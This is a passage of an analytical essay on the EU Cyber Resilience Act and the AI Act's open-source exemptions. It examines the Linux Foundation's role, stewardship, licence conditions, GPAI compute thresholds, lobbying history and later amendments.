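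The standards are late. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, noted on 13 September that none had appeared in the Official Journal. The Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* gives August 2026 as the start of public review for standards on particular types of product, and 30 October 2027 as the expected date for further standards. That is six weeks before the main duties apply, which leaves manufacturers little time. The delay doesn't prove Boehm right, since standards can be late for many reasons and the public review lets foundations comment. It also does less harm to companies that sell open-source operating systems or container software, because they can assess their own products.

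### Who should vouch for a component?

From December 2027, manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they build open-source components into their products. Article 25 allows the Commission to set up voluntary attestation programmes, in which developers, users or third parties would assess open-source software against some or all of the law's requirements. Manufacturers using the same library could then rely on one assessment. No such programme existed when Fermigier wrote.

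OpenSSF firmly opposes having stewards sign such statements themselves. It argues that an attestation implies assurance, which stewards are in no position to give, and that signing would turn non-profits into "liability intermediaries". However, a Linux Foundation guide lists taking part in attestation programmes among the voluntary steps to consider. The two positions are compatible if an independent assessor signs the statement and the steward only supplies information.

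OpenSSF's objection is reasonable, particularly if manufacturers expect the statements for free. But without attestations, each manufacturer must still do its own checking, and many will send their questions to the maintainers. People at the Prague workshop wanted to avoid this repeated work, and some asked what a manufacturer should do about a component with a single maintainer.

### The readiness surveys

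The Linux Foundation's research department, LF Europe and OpenSSF surveyed people in and around open source in 2025 and found that 62% had little or no familiarity with the CRA. In *The CRA Readiness Reality*, Liu (2026) reports that the figure rose to 66% in the 2026 survey and concludes that the awareness gap has widened. The 2026 survey's partners included Ericsson, a member of LF Europe.

The change may reflect who answered, since the second survey reached more people in the United States and Canada, where 72% were unfamiliar with the law. It is also hard to tell whether a four-point change is more than chance, because Liu doesn't give sample sizes or explain how the surveyors found respondents. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that awareness improved.

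Among people who had heard of the CRA, 54% were unclear about the difference between a manufacturer and a steward, down from 57% in 2025. Only 34% correctly gave December 2027 as the deadline for full compliance. Of the manufacturers, 41% expected to comply fully by then and 39% didn't know whether they would. These answers predate the Commission's draft guidance, which may have helped since.

The survey also found that 51% of respondents passively rely on upstream projects for security fixes, up from 46%. People at the Prague workshop said that some manufacturers write fixes but keep them private because sharing a fix might reveal which components they use. Liu estimates that organisations with private copies of open-source code maintain an average of 86, at a labour cost of about $258,000 per release. She concludes that they would do better to contribute upstream.

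The cost estimate supports that advice better than her other evidence does. Across 12,863 projects, those with contributors from more organisations tended to have better security scores (a correlation of 0.57). Liu treats this as a reason to invest in upstream projects. But well-run projects may attract more companies, in which case adding a contributor wouldn't necessarily make a project safer.

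The Linux Foundation, which ran the survey, also offers help with the CRA. Liu, who works in marketing there, ends by recommending the foundation's course on the CRA and OpenSSF's guides. The course is free, but the foundation gains if worried companies become members or worried projects ask it to host them.

### Hosting as protection from the CRA

OpenSSF explicitly invites projects without a steward to join the Linux Foundation or LF Europe, and promises them "Regulatory Fending and Risk Reduction", more credibility and better "market traction". An organisation that warns developers about a law and also offers protection from it could be accused of using fear to recruit projects.

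In the 2026 survey, 61% of non-commercial contributors were unsure whether the CRA applied to their contributions. For most of them, it doesn't. A project that individuals run and don't monetise has no duties under the CRA, and the law doesn't require it to find a steward. If such a project joins the Linux Foundation, this creates new steward duties, but they fall on the Foundation rather than the project.

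OpenSSF's *The CRA Stewards One Pager* tells foundations that a project whose software has commercial uses "is likely to need a steward". A maintainer could easily mistake that for a legal requirement.

In OpenSSF's defence, its longer playbook states that not every project needs or wants a steward, and anyone can use its guides without joining. Hosting also has practical value without any exaggeration of the law, because manufacturers will send questions to volunteer maintainers whether or not the maintainers have legal duties, and a foundation can answer some of those questions. The offer is most useful to a small non-profit that already supports a widely used library, since the non-profit would probably be a steward itself and could pass on the paperwork by handing over the project.

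## The AI Act: the open-source exemptions and the Foundation's part in them

The AI Act has no equivalent of the CRA's steward. Most of its duties fall on the *provider*, which is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. When several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates the work, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A foundation that brought companies together to train a model could therefore have a provider's duties, but it would not acquire them merely by hosting a model that somebody else uploaded.

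Open-source providers get four exemptions. All four are in binding articles, whereas the CRA's concession for unpaid projects is in a recital.

### What each exemption removes

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the regulation, unless they are prohibited, high-risk (those used in law enforcement, for example) or subject to transparency duties under Article 50, as chatbots and image generators are. A system is a model combined with other parts, such as a user interface, that make it usable. The exemption therefore covers mostly spam filters, video games and the like. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, points out that these have no duties anyway, so the exemption does little for them. It does seem to have lifted one small duty that applied until 2026, when Article 4 still required providers of all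 AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI.

Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies a tool or component for a high-risk system normally has to give the system's provider written documentation, but those who publish their tools under an open-source licence are exempt. The exemption does not cover GPAI models. If a company uses PyTorch to build a system that screens job applicants, PyTorch's developers do not have to give it any documentation, though the company must still document its own system. Recital 89 encourages open-source developers to publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its limits, but this is voluntary. The exemption is probably the most useful of the four for the Linux Foundation, which hosts PyTorch and many other tools.

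Article 53(2) concerns GPAI models. Their providers have four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Open models are exempt from the first two duties if the provider publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission reasons that an open release already makes a model transparent but reveals little about its training data or how the provider dealt with copyright. The last two duties, which cover those subjects, therefore always apply.

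The exemption removes less documentation work than it appears to. To qualify, a provider has to publish the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of integrating it, much of which would otherwise have gone into the documentation for other companies. The provider mainly avoids preparing the file for the authorities, which covers matters such as the training process, test results and energy consumption.

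Article 54(6) exempts providers outside the EU that meet the same conditions from having to appoint a representative in the EU. This mainly helps small American and Asian projects.

Neither GPAI exemption applies to models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of these models, even openly licensed ones, must meet all the duties above. They must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

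### Which licences qualify, and when money matters

Recital 102 describes a free and open-source licence as one that lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines treat these as four separate rights and require a licence to grant all of them. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies to negotiate separate terms once they pass a certain number of users. A licence may require people to credit the original developer or to share changes under the same terms.

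The guidelines also accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. The Open Source Initiative's established definition of open source is stricter and forbids any discrimination between fields of use. A model could therefore qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions without meeting that definition.

Recital 103 adds that components offered for a price or "otherwise monetised" should not benefit from the exemptions. Osborne took this to mean that developers who monetise their models lose them. But the guidelines, published three months later, allow developers to sell support, extra tools or even a premium version, as long as the purchase is optional and the open model remains free to use. The Commission later took a similar view of paid support under the CRA.

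The recital's limit on monetisation has a weak legal basis, because Articles 53(2) and 54(6) set conditions about licences and published information and don't mention payment. A company that charged for an open model could argue that a recital can't take away what an article grants. The Commission might reply that free access is part of what makes a licence free and open-source, and a court could accept either argument.

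### A free model and a paid service

Suppose a Canadian start-up trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^23 operations

The start-up's training compute is above 10^23 floating-point operations, the level at which the Commission generally treats a text-generating model as a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, and far below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The start-up releases the model under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and publishes the weights, architecture and instructions. It needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary, but it does not need technical documentation for the authorities or an EU representative.

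A year later, the start-up begins selling access to the same model on its own servers. Anyone can still download the weights and run them elsewhere, so on the Commission's reading the model keeps its exemptions. If the paid service is a chatbot, though, the start-up is also the provider of an AI system with transparency duties. It must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and Article 2(12) doesn't exempt it from this duty.

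Small changes to the business would alter the result for the model:

| What the start-up does | Do the exemptions still apply? |
|---|---|
| Sells optional support or a premium version beside the free model | Yes, for the free model |
| Checks users' identity for security, without unfair discrimination | Yes |
| Lets academics use the model free but charges businesses | No |
| Offers a new version only through its paid service | Not for the new version |
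| Offers the model only on its own free website, with paid advertisements | No |
| Requires users' personal data for marketing | No |

Another company that fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular purpose) normally doesn't become a provider. The Commission's rule of thumb is that it becomes one only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. For this model the threshold is 8 × 10^22 operations, and most fine-tuning uses far less.

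### Who argued for the exemptions

The Commission's 2021 proposal covered high-risk systems but not the models themselves, so open models needed no exemption. The Council then added general-purpose AI to the draft law, including open-source versions. Parliament drafted an exemption for open-source components, but its March 2023 text excluded general-purpose models from it.

That draft also listed signs of commercial activity, almost the same ones as in the Commission's 2022 CRA proposal. The AI exemption evidently came partly from that proposal, so arguments over one text could affect the other.

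On 14 April 2023, eight organisations asked Parliament's negotiators to remove the exclusion. GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION, Creative Commons, Wikimedia, OpenForum Europe and Open Future signed Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023). Their best example was EleutherAI, a non-profit that had published 16 models, each at 154 stages of its training, so that researchers could study how models learn. Under the draft, that project might have needed almost 2,500 entries in an EU database.

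Parliament kept the exclusion in the position it adopted in June. Six of the eight organisations, all except Wikimedia and OpenForum Europe, responded on 26 July with a longer paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked for basic duties for all foundation models and heavier duties only for models that were commercially deployed or exceeded some threshold. They argued that volunteers could not run a quality management system or promise to keep documents for ten years.

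The final law has two levels of duties and a threshold, much as the paper proposed. It is more lenient on technical documentation, which the six organisations had accepted as a basic duty for every foundation model, whereas Article 53(2) exempts open models from most of it. The similarity is good evidence that the coalition's ideas were in circulation, but it doesn't show that the paper decided the outcome, since others were pressing similar points. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* also objected to the exclusion of models, and GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* describes lobbying that went back to 2021.

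Jordan Maris, who works on EU policy for the Open Source Initiative, claims a more direct role. In a forum discussion of *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, he wrote that he "was responsible for creating an exemption" in a previous job with the EU. This is only his own account, but it is compatible with an April 2025 letter in which members of Parliament said that Parliament had added the exemption.

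LF Europe signed neither the April letter nor the July paper. A web search found no letter or submission from it on the AI Act before adoption, though it may have lobbied in private or through a Commission consultation. It seems to have focused on the CRA. Three days after the April letter on AI, it signed the Eclipse Foundation's letter on the CRA. OpenForum Europe signed both letters. ITPro's article on the July paper, *What's the EU's problem with open source?*, mentions LF Europe only for its objections to the CRA.

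### What the Foundation did after adoption

The Foundation's main contribution was to publish Osborne's guide in April 2025. Osborne warned developers that the exemptions are "not blank cheques", and the Linux Foundation Europe newsletter repeated the point to members. The guide describes the law without objecting to it. It ends by calling on the open-source community to find out how much developers know about the AI Act and inform them, to write guidance on duties and suitable licences, and to build open tools for testing the safety and performance of models. Unlike Boehm's post on the CRA, it makes no demands that can be compared with the legal text. Work on open testing tools would also benefit the Linux Foundation's own projects, since PyTorch is one of the tools Osborne recommends.

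The second call quickly led to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (Osborne, Gahntz, Kaffee and colleagues, 2025), an August 2025 paper explaining the GPAI duties in more detail. Its authors, from Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation, wrote in their own names. They considered it unsettled when publishing a free model counts as commercial activity, and suggested that the CRA's treatment of unmonetised software might guide the answer. If courts agree, the campaign for the CRA will have helped open AI models too. Models developed solely for scientific research are outside the AI Act in any case.

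The 2024 Model Openness Framework from GenAI Commons, the Linux Foundation's working group on generative AI, recommends permissive licences for a model's code, data and documentation. In March 2025 the group presented a draft of OpenMDW, a single permissive licence that covers all of these and the weights. Osborne, Gahntz and colleagues expect OpenMDW to satisfy the AI Act's test. One of them works for the organisation behind the licence, but their judgement looks sound, because a permissive licence grants all four rights the test requires. The licence alone can't secure the exemptions, because a provider must also publish the required information and avoid monetising the model.

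It is less clear whether the Foundation influenced the GPAI code of practice, a voluntary set of measures that providers can follow to show that they comply. The first two drafts required an acceptable-use policy and a ban on certain uses, which both conflict with open-source licences. The Open Source Initiative took part in the drafting, objected to the first draft and, when the second was no better, wrote to the chairs with "like-minded organizations" that it doesn't name. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, fixed both problems. According to OpenForum Europe's *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source* (2025), providers could now answer "none exists" when asked for their acceptable-use policy, and a measure against copyright-infringing uses no longer applied to open models. Osborne credits "open source advocates" for the first change but doesn't claim that the Foundation played a part.

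The final code reversed a small part of this. Open-source providers who follow the code must warn users in the model's documentation that they may not use the model to infringe copyright. The warning only restricts what the law already forbids, so it doesn't affect the licence.

### Dates that have changed since the guide

Osborne's guide said that most high-risk duties would start in August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons. The guide gave 2 August 2026 as the date for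 the transparency duties.

The Omnibus did not amend the GPAI exemption. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which marks the amendments, shows none there. GPAI duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

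The Omnibus adds a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and Article 2(12) does not exempt open-source systems from such bans. The ban also covers a general image generator if it foreseeably produces this material and lacks reasonable safeguards. When judging safeguards, authorities should consider how easily users can get round them without "significant technical modification". A filter that anyone can switch off by deleting a line of code would probably not be enough, but a provider has a better defence if users must retrain the model. When safeguards fail, the corrective measures expected of a provider depend partly on whether the release was open, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

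### Restricted licences and powerful models

Meta calls its Llama models open source, but its licence forbids using them to train other AI systems and requires developers of very successful products to negotiate special terms. In April 2025, 31 members of Parliament, 30 from five political groups and one unattached, asked the Commission to declare that such models don't qualify. In their letter, which the Open Source Initiative published as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), they argued that the restrictions block competition and that smaller companies can't judge the risks because information about code and training data is missing.

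The exemption is for models that anyone may use freely, so a licence that excludes the largest competitors does not qualify, however few companies it affects. The July 2025 guidelines list user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence, and Osborne, Gahntz and colleagues accordingly give a Llama 3 model as an example that is not exempt. Meta's position has some merit, since most small companies never reach the user limit and can download, study and adapt Llama much as they would an open model. The members of Parliament were less successful on training data. A provider can keep the data and training code private and still qualify if it publishes the summary required of every GPAI provider. Maris argues that large companies benefit from equating open source with open weights, because lawmakers find it a convenient way to avoid the legal difficulties of sharing data.

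LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* argued that open research is essential for developing large models safely and for Europe's competitiveness and sovereignty. The July 2023 paper gave an example of the safety benefit. When an app that turned photos into portraits produced sexualised images of women, a reporter could search the public training data and find pictures that contributed to the problem, whereas a closed model would have let her see only the results.

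The European Commission's *Recital 104* states that transparency is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk. This seems right for the duties at stake. Openness is a reasonable substitute for documentation, but outsiders who discover a dangerous capability after release can't withdraw the weights. The Open Source Initiative made a similar point when it opposed acceptable-use policies, observing that downstream users can remove or ignore restrictions. If that is true, testing before release matters more for a powerful open model than for a closed one, whose provider can still change it or cut off access.

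This rule may burden few projects. In August 2025, Osborne, Gahntz and colleagues knew of no model above the threshold with a qualifying open-source licence, though that is less likely to last as training runs grow. A provider can also try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Foundation's guide doesn't call for powerful open models to be exempt, but the better open testing tools it recommends would help their providers meet the duties.
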